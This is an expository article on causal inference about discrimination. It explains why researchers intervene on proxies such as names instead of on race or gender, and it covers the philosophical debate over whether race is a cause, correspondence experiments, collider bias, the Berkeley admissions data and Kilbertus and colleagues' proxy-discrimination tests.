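# Intervening on proxies when a protected attribute cannot be intervened on: causal inference about discrimination

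## What are a causal intervention, a protected attribute and a proxy?

Causal inference about discrimination is the study of whether a person's gender, race or similar characteristic affects how they are treated by others, such as employers, lenders, prosecutors or computer models. These characteristics are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids treating people worse because of them or most people think it wrong to do so. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, forbids American employers to discriminate by race or sex.

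A difference in outcomes between groups does not show whether discrimination took place, because the groups may differ in other ways. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states the causal idea behind much of the research, that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse because of her race. Researchers usually look for a cause by changing something and observing what follows. They cannot assign a job applicant a gender or a race, so they instead change a proxy, which is something they can change that carries information about the attribute. The standard example is the name at the top of a résumé.

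### A hiring example

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Take four variables: an applicant's gender (A), name (P), qualifications (X) and the employer's decision (R). Gender influences the name, since parents name girls and boys differently. It may also influence qualifications, say because schools steer girls and boys towards different subjects. The employer reads the name and the qualifications and decides. The graph therefore has two routes from gender to the decision:

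A → P → R
A → X → R

Name and qualifications are mediators here because they lie on a path from cause to effect. Gender confounds the relation between name and decision because it affects both the name and, through qualifications, the decision. There is no direct arrow from A to R because this employer sees only written applications. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim because, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) point out in *Causal Inference*, it asserts that no direct effect exists.

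Each arrow represents a dependence in a structural equation, a formula that gives a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term covering everything else. The equation for the name is P = f(A, N), where N is the noise. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) treat such equations as assignments, like lines in a computer program that starts with gender and the noise terms, computes the name and the qualifications, and then computes the decision. They also note that different causal structures can usually produce the same joint distribution of the data. The data alone will therefore rarely identify the graph, so anyone who uses one has to defend it as an assumption.

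An intervention, written do(P = p), replaces the equation for P with the fixed value p, which removes the arrows into P from the graph. The assumption that all other equations stay the same is called autonomy or modularity. It can fail, and Wang and colleagues mention medical treatments that change how patients behave or report their symptoms. Similarly, an employer who suspects they are being tested may stop reading applications in the normal way.

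### Conditioning on a name and setting a name

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job. Ninety of the women have a woman's name, and ten have a name that readers take for a man's. Ninety of the men have a man's name, and ten have a name that readers take for a woman's. The only qualification that counts is an engineering degree, which 30% of the women and 60% of the men have, regardless of name. The first employer interviews everyone with the degree and never looks at the name.

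Of the 100 applicants with a woman's name, 27 women and 6 men have the degree, so 33 get an interview. Of the 100 with a man's name, 3 women and 54 men have the degree, so 57 get an interview. The interview rates differ by 24 percentage points, but the name has no effect on who gets an interview. The employer would interview the same 90 people with degrees whether all 200 applications had a woman's name or a man's name.

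A second employer also requires the degree but throws out a third of the qualified applications with a woman's name. The table gives the interview rates for both.

| | Applicants who have a woman's name | Applicants who have a man's name | Everyone set to a woman's name | Everyone set to a man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer (ignores names) | 33% | 57% | 45% | 45% |
| Second employer (penalises women's names) | 22% | 57% | 30% | 45% |

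Conditioning on the name suggests a penalty of 35 points at the second employer, where the name costs 15. The two calculations differ only in how they weight women and men. Conditioning on a woman's name uses the mix among people who bear one, nine women to one man. Setting the name uses the mix in the whole pool, half and half:

P(R | do(P = p)) = Σₐ P(R | P = p, A = a) × P(A = a)

The formula gives the right answer here because gender is the only common cause of name and decision, and it is recorded. If parents' income also affected both the choice of name and the chance of a degree, and nobody had recorded it, the formula would give the wrong answer.

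Statisticians often express the same idea in terms of potential outcomes. Each applicant has one outcome R(woman's name) and another R(man's name), and the causal effect for that applicant is the difference between them. Only one of the two can be observed, so researchers usually estimate the average difference over many applicants. This notation requires the treatment to be one definite thing. Obesity is the standard example of a treatment that fails this requirement, because people can reach a body-mass index above 30 in many ways, which have different effects on the heart. A printed name meets the requirement much better.

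An interventional question is about the average result of an action, while a counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular person, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, you say "heads", and you lose. Saying heads or tails makes no difference on average, but given how the coin landed, saying "tails" would have won you $10,000. Complaints of discrimination are often counterfactual, and even a randomized experiment cannot in general settle them, because no experiment shows both outcomes for the same person.

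### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) starts from an American court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". This question is about a direct effect, so it excludes the influence of gender on qualifications and of qualifications on hiring.

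The second employer interviews 58 of the 100 men and 21 of the 100 women, so in this model the total effect of being a woman is to lower the chance of an interview by 37 percentage points. Holding the degree at a fixed value for everybody isolates the part of the effect that does not run through qualifications, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. It is a loss of about 27 points if everyone has the degree and zero if nobody does, so its size depends on the value chosen.

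The natural direct effect does not require that choice. It keeps qualifications as they would be if the applicant were a man and changes gender only along the remaining route, the name. Women with men's rate of degrees would get 42 interviews per hundred, 16 fewer than men's 58. For the natural indirect effect, men keep their names but have women's rate of degrees. They would get 29 interviews per hundred, a loss of 29. Pearl says the natural indirect effect can be used to forecast the gap that would remain if employers had no way to learn an applicant's gender.

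The two parts add up to 45, more than the total of 37, because in this example a woman's name hurts only those who have the degree. In a linear system, they would add up to exactly the total. We cannot calculate whether the part that runs through qualifications is itself unjust. Kilbertus and colleagues call a mediator a resolving variable if people are prepared to accept its influence as non-discriminatory.

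All of these sums set A to "woman" or "man" as if that were an ordinary operation. On paper it is.

### Three operations that share the name "intervention"

An auditor can intervene on a hiring model's input by overwriting one field in an applicant's data and leaving the rest alone. This tests whether the model's output depends on that field. It is easy to do even for gender, because the auditor changes the recorded value and not the person. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize this distinction by using separate symbols for a person's true features and the algorithm's inputs. The test requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not how gender affects education in the real world.

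They illustrate it with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, applied to data in which the two inputs are always equal. The output varies with the second input when we condition on it, but doesn't change when we overwrite it, which is correct because the model never uses that input.

However, a model with no gender field passes the test automatically, even if it relies heavily on names. Altering the row can also produce a combination of attributes that rarely or never occurs in real populations. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of changing a person's race while keeping their zip code.

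One kind of intervention sets a proxy and lets its effects respond. Suppose that, in the years before the application, firms gave internships more readily to students with men's names. The causal graph then also has an arrow from the name, P, to the qualifications, X. The operation do(P = p) changes the name and any qualifications that depend on it. The result shows how decisions would change if people had a different name, which depends on the world as well as the model. Estimating it requires a causal graph, or an experiment that actually changes people's names early enough to affect their qualifications. If the name affects nothing else that the model reads, this operation gives the same result as overwriting the name field.

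Researchers who explain the predictions of models disagree about whether to account for the causal relations between real-world features. Janzing and colleagues leave these relations out, while *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which concerns a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, deliberately includes them. Both approaches can be right because they answer different questions.

**Changing the attribute itself.** To estimate how a person would have fared as a member of another group, we must also change everything the attribute affects. For gender, this includes name, schooling, and perhaps marital status and income. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) considers whether a 27-year-old male loan applicant's 60 per cent chance of approval would have been the same for a woman. Changing only the gender entry in his record does not answer this question. We would need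 the record he would have had as a woman, which no data set contains.

A linear model with the same arrows, adapted from one that Kilbertus and colleagues use, shows how far the three can differ. Leaving out the noise terms, let

P = αA, X = γA + βP, R = λP + μX.

Overwriting the name field by one unit changes the decision score by λ. Setting the name in the causal system changes the score by λ + μβ, because the name also affects qualifications, which in turn affect the score. Changing gender by one unit changes the score by α(λ + μβ) + μγ. The first term is the effect of the name multiplied by α, the effect of gender on the name. The second term, μγ, is the effect of gender through qualifications that does not involve the name, so even a flawless experiment on names would not measure it.

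### Two meanings of "proxy"

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable downstream of the protected attribute that someone has chosen to label a proxy. They have in mind an observable, clearly defined variable that correlates with the attribute and should not affect the decision. Their examples are names, visual features and the languages a family speaks at home. The researcher changes the proxy to learn what it causes.

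In the literature on auditing, "proxy" often means a guess at a person's protected attribute. Lenders in the United States generally may not collect the race of applicants for loans other than mortgages, so a regulator who wants to compare racial groups has no labels. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) describes the usual remedy, imputing the missing labels with a predictive model. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, takes the probability of each race given a surname, multiplies it by the share of that race's population living in the person's area, and rescales the results to sum to one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used imputation in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans. A surname can thus be a proxy in both senses, because an experimenter can put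 it on an application to test its effect and an auditor can use it to guess the applicant's race.

Fairness measured on guessed labels need not hold for the true groups, because each guessed group contains people who belong to other groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race on file, matched to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. Of the 379,681 people whom a version of the method labelled Black, 82,036 had reported being white. The gap between Black and white voters' monthly premiums was $2.66 with self-reported race and $3.42 with guessed race, while the gap between Asian and white voters shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. Mixing the groups would by itself have cut the Black–white gap to $1.71, but the errors were also correlated with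 the racial and economic make-up of neighbourhoods, which is correlated with premiums, and this raised the estimate. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, show that a model corrected to be fair across guessed groups can remain unfair across the true ones.

Imputation is an answer to missing data. The causal question calls for a proxy that somebody can change.

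### The correspondence experiment

The main research design built on such a proxy is the correspondence experiment, also known as an audit experiment. Researchers send out applications that are the same except for a signal of the attribute, usually a name, and compare success rates. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) states that the experimenter manipulates only what the recipient reads about the attribute, not the attribute itself.

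Each application gets a name at random. In the graph, this removes the arrow from gender to name, which removes the confounding that produced the false 24-point gap at the first employer. Comparing applications that have different names is then equivalent to setting the name and comparing the results.

The effect in question is on the decision-maker. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) describes the standard definition of this effect as the difference between how a decision-maker would respond to one applicant and how they would respond to a differently racialized applicant instead. This definition does not require any applicant to change race. Leavitt's unit of analysis is one decision-maker facing one decision, because the same person may respond differently on another day.

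*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) shows what the design requires in practice. The researchers began with the Fortune 500 list of large American companies and kept those with enough entry-level vacancies in enough places. They tried to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white applicant in each pair, for a total of roughly 84,000 applications. They used distinctive names to signal race and gender, and randomly assigned each fictitious applicant an education and a work history, so that these could be related to the names only by chance. They then monitored the phone numbers and e-mail addresses on the applications and recorded whether an employer tried to contact each applicant.

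Eight applications provide little information about any single vacancy. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) therefore distinguishes the callbacks researchers count from the callback rate they would find if they could send the same job a very large number of applications from each group. If an employer calls back two of four white applicants and one of four Black applicants, its underlying callback rates for the two groups may differ, or they may be equal and the gap due to chance.

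## Why can gender or race usually not be intervened on?

Correspondence experiments randomize names because researchers cannot randomize gender or race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) illustrates an experiment that could do so with *The Sneetches*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss in which some creatures have stars on their bellies. A machine adds or removes the stars, so a researcher could observe how others treat the same Sneetch with and without a star. Among humans, the nearest equivalent is a person who passes as a member of another race, but almost all the evidence on passing is anecdotal. The Council adds that if machines could change people's race, a deep racial hierarchy could not last, because members of the disadvantaged group would switch.

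Statisticians and philosophers give several reasons why a person's actual race or gender usually cannot be intervened on. Experimenters cannot assign these attributes, and someone whose race or gender changed might not remain the same person. The attributes also come before almost everything else that researchers measure, and they may not vary independently of a person's other traits. Finally, many different changes could count as a change of race or gender. Some of these problems are only obstacles to research, while others would mean that the question "what if she had been a man?" has no definite answer.

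### Holland's rule

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland made the best-known argument that race and gender are not causes. He starts from potential outcomes. A person has two potential outcomes only if they could have received either treatment. A pupil who had one kind of schooling could have had another, so schooling is a possible cause of test results. Holland denies that the pupil could have had another race or gender. He and Donald Rubin, who developed this approach to causation, summed up the rule as "no causation without manipulation".

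The rule only requires the manipulation to be possible in principle, so an experiment that no ethics board would approve can still satisfy it.

Holland compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching is a treatment, since the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a doubtful case because it is voluntary. An experimenter who prevented her from studying would be imposing something on her, which is more like coaching. Being a woman is an attribute, so in Holland's view the third explanation can only mean that women did better on the exam than men.

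He also gives a short proof. Let A(u) be the attribute of person u, with possible values a and b. The outcome Y_a(u) is defined only for people whose attribute is a, and Y_b(u) only for people whose attribute is b. Nobody has both values, so the effect Y_a(u) − Y_b(u) is undefined for everyone.

However, nobody receives both treatments in a drug trial either. Holland distinguishes the two cases by claiming that a patient who took the drug could have gone without it, whereas a person's attribute could not have been different. The proof therefore depends on that claim and doesn't support it. Holland calls a diagram with an arrow from an attribute to an outcome meaningless, which would rule out the hiring graph above if the claim is right.

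*Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) applies the rule to regression analyses, in which researchers often report a "race effect" and interpret it causally. Holland considers the causal interpretation a mistake, though he thinks race can still help researchers understand the effects of other causes. He writes that causes are experiences people undergo, while attributes are things they possess. As a white man, he finds it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

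### Causes that no experimenter can assign

That no experimenter can assign race or gender is a weak reason to deny that they are causes. The moon's gravity causes the tides, though no one can manipulate it, an example *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives two other examples, that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes and that being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries. What people can manipulate also changes over time. Doctors once had no way to lower a patient's cholesterol, and it would be odd to say that cholesterol became a cause only when they found one.

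Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, proposes a different test, under which a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is therefore a cause, because hormone levels and height respond to it. The operation do(X = x) then describes a change that nature could make, whether or not a human could. *Types of causes* similarly argues that states such as being female can have counterfactuals, just as actions can. It also distinguishes what is a cause from what to change, since a reformer would normally target sexism and not sex.

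Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the same conclusion in a 2014 commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, places them among those who think that race is a cause even though it cannot be manipulated in Holland's sense. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* attributes much of the dispute to philosophers asking what a causal claim means while epidemiologists ask whether their data justify one. On this account, it would be very strange to deny that sex or race can be a cause of anything, but more care is needed when claiming that a particular group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean.

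Complaints of discrimination are closer to the second kind of claim. A rejected applicant says that a particular employer would have decided differently if she had been of another race. We cannot work out what to imagine in her case just from the general truth that race is a cause.

### Marcellesi's reconstruction

The claim that a person could not have had another race is about more than the limits of experimenters. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument that rests on it:

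1. Race is a necessary property of a person, meaning one that the person could not have lacked.
2. Therefore, a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. Therefore, no statement of the form "had this person been of another race, then ..." can be true, except in the empty sense in which some logicians count anything as true if it starts from an impossibility.
4. Therefore, the effect of race on an individual is undefined.
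5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

It follows that race is not a cause. Steps 2 to 4 depend on step 1 and on the definition of an individual effect, so Marcellesi argues against steps 1 and 5.

Marcellesi argues against the fifth using one of Holland's own examples. Holland denies that achievement in primary school can cause a pupil's choice of secondary school, because he finds it hard to see how achievement could be a treatment. But a pupil's results plainly affect which schools will admit her. Marcellesi concludes that some real causes fall outside the potential-outcomes approach, and he points to research methods that do not define causes by counterfactuals. This reply may allow race to count as a cause, but it helps little with discrimination, because a complaint of discrimination is that the person would have fared differently if they had been of another race.

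Marcellesi's objection to the first premise is more useful here. Holland reasons that because race could not be a treatment in an experiment, it is a necessary property. Marcellesi answers that a situation can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. He would replace Holland's motto with "no causation without counterfactual states".

He also doubts that the experiment is impossible. Suppose that a person's race is a function of biological and environmental factors. Thirty days after conception, scientists could randomly assign the biological factors by genetic engineering and the environmental ones by swapping embryos between mothers. This can't be done today and would be unethical, but it would break no law of logic or nature, and Holland accepts experiments that are merely impractical or unethical.

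Marcellesi concedes that his experiment does not assign race if race depends partly on who one's biological parents are. This concession is large because, as Leavitt notes, nearly all accounts of race and ethnicity base membership on descent, although in some of them social convention makes descent matter. A swapped child could grow up as a member of another race if membership depends on the descent that others presume. But if it depends on actual ancestry, changing an embryo's genes would not change its race, because the embryo would still have the same ancestors.

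Marcellesi then argues that we must treat race as a cause to explain discrimination. He imagines a society with two racial groups and one employer, who pays members of the first group 30% less for equivalent jobs. Workers in the two groups have the same degrees, experience, skills and preferences. The obvious explanation is that a worker from the first group earns less because of her race and the employer's low opinion of her group's work. On this explanation, she would have earned more as a member of the other group. Researchers who reject it usually say the cause is the employer's perception of race.

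The example is persuasive partly because Marcellesi stipulates that the workers are alike in every other respect that matters for wages, which makes it easy to imagine a difference in race alone.

### Personal identity and independent variation

Holland objected that an attribute can change only if the person changes and is "no longer the same unit". In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) thinks that this question of personal identity is irrelevant and that what matters is whether race alone can be varied.

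His reason comes from the logic of randomized trials. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have cured them, or taking it may only indicate that they would have recovered anyway. We can distinguish these explanations in a trial because the treated and untreated groups are alike on average in everything except the drug. If a person's group membership could not change without changing all their other properties, we could not distinguish what membership causes from what it merely indicates, and calling it a cause would arguably make no sense.

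If race could vary while everything else stayed the same, we could make the distinction, and it would not matter whether the altered applicant was the same person. Trials already compare different people and estimate an average effect. Weinberger is not sure that race can vary in this way, but he replaces a metaphysical question about personal identity with the question of whether the other variables can be held fixed.

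### Traits that come after the attribute

When researchers cannot randomize a treatment, they usually adjust for traits that people had before they received it. This is hard to do for race and gender because they begin so early. A person's sex is set at conception, so schooling, occupation, working hours and income all come later and may be effects of it.

A lecture from Carnegie Mellon University uses the gender pay gap as its example. Women are more likely to work part-time, tend to have fewer years of job experience, and more often work in low-paid occupations. An analyst who adjusts for these differences compares women and men with similar jobs and careers. If gender affected their jobs and careers, the comparison leaves out the effects it had on pay through them.

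Adjusting for a later trait can give the wrong answer even to analysts who want only the direct effect and may be happy to leave those effects out. Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are very able, but the analyst has no record of who they are. The firm promotes all the able staff and half of the less able men. It pays able male managers $100,000 and able female managers $90,000.

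| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Able managers | 50, paid $100,000 | 50, paid $90,000 |
| Less able managers | 25, paid $70,000 | None |
| Other staff | 25, paid $40,000 | 50, paid $40,000 |
| Average pay of managers | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Average pay of everyone | $77,500 | $65,000 |

The average woman earns $12,500 less than the average man. Once the analyst adjusts for rank, the gap disappears, because managers of both sexes average $90,000 and everyone else earns $40,000. Yet the firm pays each female manager $10,000 less than an equally able man, and it promotes less able men but not less able women.

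Adjusting for rank hides the discrimination in promotion because promotion is one way gender affects pay. It hides the discrimination in managers' pay for a different reason. Ability affects both rank and pay, so the women who became managers are on average more able than the men who did, and their greater ability offsets the lower pay. Statisticians call this collider bias because arrows from gender and ability meet at rank in a causal graph. Recording ability would solve the problem in this example, but real data may leave out many traits like it.

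Leaving rank out gives the correct total effect here because ability is equally common in both groups. But an analyst who reports only the $12,500 cannot say how much of it comes from promotion and how much from managers' pay.

### People who do not exist in the data

Tolbert argues that we should withhold judgment on whether race is a cause. His claim is about what we can know, so it is compatible with race being a cause. In his view, it is reasonable not to conclude that one variable causes another when many unmeasured factors could explain the relation between them, and this is always the case with race.

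Part of his case rests on a condition known as positivity. If X stands for the traits a researcher adjusts for, every combination of them that occurs in the population must include people of each race:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every race a and every combination x that occurs.

A society can be so unequal that this condition fails. In the American South before the Civil War, no enslaved person held a privileged position, so no data could show how people in such positions would have fared had they been enslaved. The United States today has affluent Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones, but in some areas they are rare, which makes it hard to separate the effects of race from those of poverty there.

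The main objection, which Tolbert credits to Daniel Malinsky, is that income and neighbourhood come after race, so a well-designed study of race's total effect would not adjust for them. It might adjust for age and gender, and there are people of every race at every age. Tolbert replies that wealth and status also help to create races, which would mean that causation runs in both directions. He draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that a society turns an ethnic group into a race by giving it a place in a hierarchy.

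This reply does not fully answer the objection. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, but giving each variable a date can often remove one. For example, a group's poverty in one generation may affect how others classify its children in the next. That would be a reason to adjust for the group's earlier position, but not for an applicant's own income thirty years after her birth.

Missing combinations of race and other traits are also less of a problem for experimenters, who can write a résumé for a kind of applicant who rarely exists. Leavitt argues that a case file pairing one racial category with traits more typical of another is unusual but still meaningful, because membership in a racial category depends on descent, not on those traits. The problem would be more serious if the traits were part of what race is. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* quotes the philosopher James Woodward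 on such cases, in which nobody could separate the effects of the supposed cause from those of other variables, even in thought.

### Many versions of the intervention

Even if race could vary independently, there might be too many ways to vary it. Obesity has the same problem, which is why the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman hold that its effect on mortality is not well defined.

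Pearl answers that do(obesity = x) refers to the smallest change that would make obesity equal to x, with everything that responds to obesity free to respond as usual, rather than to diet, exercise or any other method. He compares obesity to tire pressure, which can change only if the volume, temperature or amount of gas changes. Each of these changes has side effects, but people still accept that tire pressure has a definite effect on how bumpy a ride is. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) extends this defence to race and argues that such an ideal intervention provides information about the effects of variables that people can manipulate.

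The comparison works if the outcome depends on the pressure and not on how it came about. Total cholesterol, which Tolbert discusses, fails the equivalent condition because its effect depends on its makeup. Early research on heart disease treated it as the sum of LDL and HDL, but higher LDL makes heart disease more likely, while higher HDL makes it less likely. A total of 200 could be 150 LDL and 50 HDL or 120 LDL and 80 HDL, with different risks. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect, even for an all-powerful experimenter.

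Race seems more like cholesterol than tire pressure, at least when the outcome is as broad as income. The category "Black" in American data includes recent Nigerian immigrants, whom selective immigration policies may have favoured for their education, and descendants of enslaved people, whose families had far less chance to build wealth. Tolbert suggests that ancestry, immigration history and wealth may each have a more stable relation to income than race does. Pearl says that obesity should ideally be described by a list of many factors, and his argument depends on researchers being able to specify that list. For race, people disagree about what such a list should include. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* traces the whole debate over racial counterfactuals to the question of what race is.

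The same problem arises for gender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* considers the claim that being female causes a person to suffer discrimination in hiring or pay. One reading involves an operation that changes an applicant's sex but not her qualifications. Other readings involve quite different changes, which may affect discrimination differently.

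Weinberger gives three examples of interventions for race: changing a person's appearance, changing how others in a particular setting see that person, and changing whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities. One solution is to talk about the effect of race only after naming the intervention. Weinberger accepts this as a first step, but thinks researchers must also show that the intervention is the right one for the kind of discrimination they want to detect.

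### An embryo and last week's applicant

Weinberger uses Marcellesi's example of an embryo to show why. Suppose a firm turned down a Black applicant last week and she suspects discrimination. Even if scientists could have changed her genes before birth and made her white, and we knew how her life would then have gone, we still would not know whether the firm discriminated against her.

Suppose a firm rejects every Black applicant, including a woman who applied last week. Changing her race by changing her genes might also have changed her friends and ambitions, leading her to become a doctor in another city and never apply. The firm would not have hired her in either case, so comparing the two shows no effect of race on whether she got the job, even though the firm discriminated against her.

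Race can affect who gets a job even if the firm never learns applicants' race and hires everyone with a certain degree. If a rejected applicant who isn't white had been a white child, she might have gone to a better school, earned the degree and got the job. Comparing that outcome with her actual one shows an effect of race, and perhaps a serious injustice in the schools, but the firm treated her exactly as it would have treated anyone with the same application.

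The embryo experiment measures the effect of race over a whole life. The applicant's complaint is about one decision, made after she had her schooling, work history and reasons for applying. To test it, we would hold these fixed and change only what the firm could learn or guess about her race from her application.

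## How can a predictor be tested and corrected by intervening on a proxy?

Researchers change what a firm can learn about race from an application by changing a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test for predictors and developed a method for correcting those that fail. A predictor here is any rule or model whose output someone wants to examine for discrimination.

The main reason to separate a protected attribute from its proxies is that the attribute itself is hard to intervene on. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of an employer who turns down a pregnant woman. To ask how the employer would have treated her as a man, we have to decide whether she was born male or only seemed male to the employer, and whether the man is pregnant. Changing the name on her application raises none of these questions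 and is easy for an experimenter to do, though Kilbertus points out that it cannot detect discrimination she faced before she applied. Another reason to separate the two is that data sets often record the attribute imperfectly.

### Acceptable and suspect routes

The method requires a causal graph and a moral judgment about the variables in it. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe an employer who considers applicants' education and hobbies, both of which gender influences. They treat education as a legitimate criterion but a mechanical hobby as a proxy, because such a hobby mostly indicates that the applicant is a man.

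Kilbertus and colleagues offer two ways to record such judgments. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every route from the attribute to the decision is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has marked as a proxy, such as the hobby. Under the skeptic viewpoint, only routes through a resolving variable, such as education, are free from suspicion. The viewpoints differ over variables that nobody has marked. Suppose women more often have gaps in their employment history and the employer counts these against applicants. A benevolent analyst accepts the resulting disadvantage unless the gaps are marked as a proxy, while a skeptic objects until someone shows that they are a fair criterion.

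The same variable can be labeled a proxy or a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues list the languages a family speaks at home among possible proxies. But they also use language skills as an example of a resolving variable, because an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin can still have good reason to require certain language skills.

Each viewpoint has a definition that refers only to arrows. A predictor exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the attribute through a proxy to the predictor. It exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads from the attribute to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable. Arrows show where an influence is possible but not how strong it is, and influences along different paths can cancel. A predictor with potential proxy discrimination may therefore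 not respond to the proxy.

### Setting the proxy and comparing the results

To find out whether the proxy makes a difference overall, we intervene on it. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The first employer in the earlier example passes, because it would interview 45% of applicants whether they all had women's names or all had men's names. The second fails, because it would interview 30% if they all had women's names and 45% if they all had men's.

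The equation compares whole distributions. Suppose everyone would get a score of 50 with a man's name, but with a woman's name half would get 0 and half would get 100. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a weaker test that compares only averages, and this predictor passes it because the average is 50 either way. It fails the main test, as it should, because the name changes everyone's score.

A predictor can have equal success rates across groups in the records and still fail a test that intervenes on the proxy. Makhlouf and Zhioua's survey gives a hypothetical example of a system for firing teachers, where the variable of concern is whether a teacher's class started the year with high or low scores. Half of the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start with high scores, and half are in poor ones, where only 20% do. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started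 high and 5.8% of those whose classes started low. But in rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of those with high-scoring classes. Makhlouf and colleagues calculate that the system would fire 13% of teachers if every teacher had a low-scoring class, compared with 4.4% if every teacher had a high-scoring one. This difference doesn't show in the overall rates because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have low-scoring classes.

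Conversely, a predictor can pass the test and still discriminate blatantly. A model that reads the gender field and selects every man and no women for interviews would pass, because changing the names would not change its decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues exclude this case by considering only predictors that do not read the attribute. The first employer meets that restriction and passes the test, despite interviewing 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether we regard the engineering degree as a resolving variable.

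### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example of a possible resolving variable comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. There were 8,442 male applicants and 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The gap was larger in the six biggest departments, for which University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives these figures:

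| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions and admission rates had stayed the same, the six departments would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women, according to the University of Pennsylvania calculation. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population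 disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

In the causal graph, gender may affect admission directly or through choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues follow Pearl in treating department as a resolving variable, so only the direct effect would count as discrimination. The figures show little sign of a direct effect against women. They would be misleading if some unrecorded trait affected both choice of department and the chance of admission, the same problem ability caused in the pay example.

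Even if the direct effect is zero, the conclusion that there was no discrimination depends on labelling department a resolving variable. Kilbertus calls that label a strong normative statement, because some departments may have had discriminatory policies or been so hostile to women that few applied. Anyone who thinks this happened should not accept the label, and the same figures then show unresolved discrimination.

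### What the records cannot decide

Most tests of fairness in machine learning are observational, meaning they depend only on how often each combination of attribute, features, prediction and outcome occurs. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome, such as all borrowers who would repay.

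Such tests can fail to distinguish acceptable routes from unacceptable ones. Suppose every woman applies to English and every man to engineering, and a university admits 30% of the women and 60% of the men. Its committees may respond only to the department or only to gender. The records would be identical in both cases, but if department is a resolving variable, only the second case is unresolved discrimination.

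Kilbertus and colleagues prove a stronger result (Theorem 1). No observational test can in general determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if we know which variables are resolving. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds, each with an attribute A, features X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y. In the first, A affects X₁, X₁ alone determines the chance of Y, and X₂ is X₁ − A. In the second, A affects Y directly, X₂ is Y plus noise, and X₁ is A + X₂. The probabilities can be chosen so that both worlds produce exactly the same data and the best score for predicting Y equals X₁ in both. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the first world has no unresolved discrimination, because A influences the score only through X₁. The second world does have unresolved discrimination, because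 the score combines A with X₂, and A reaches it along paths that contain no resolving variable.

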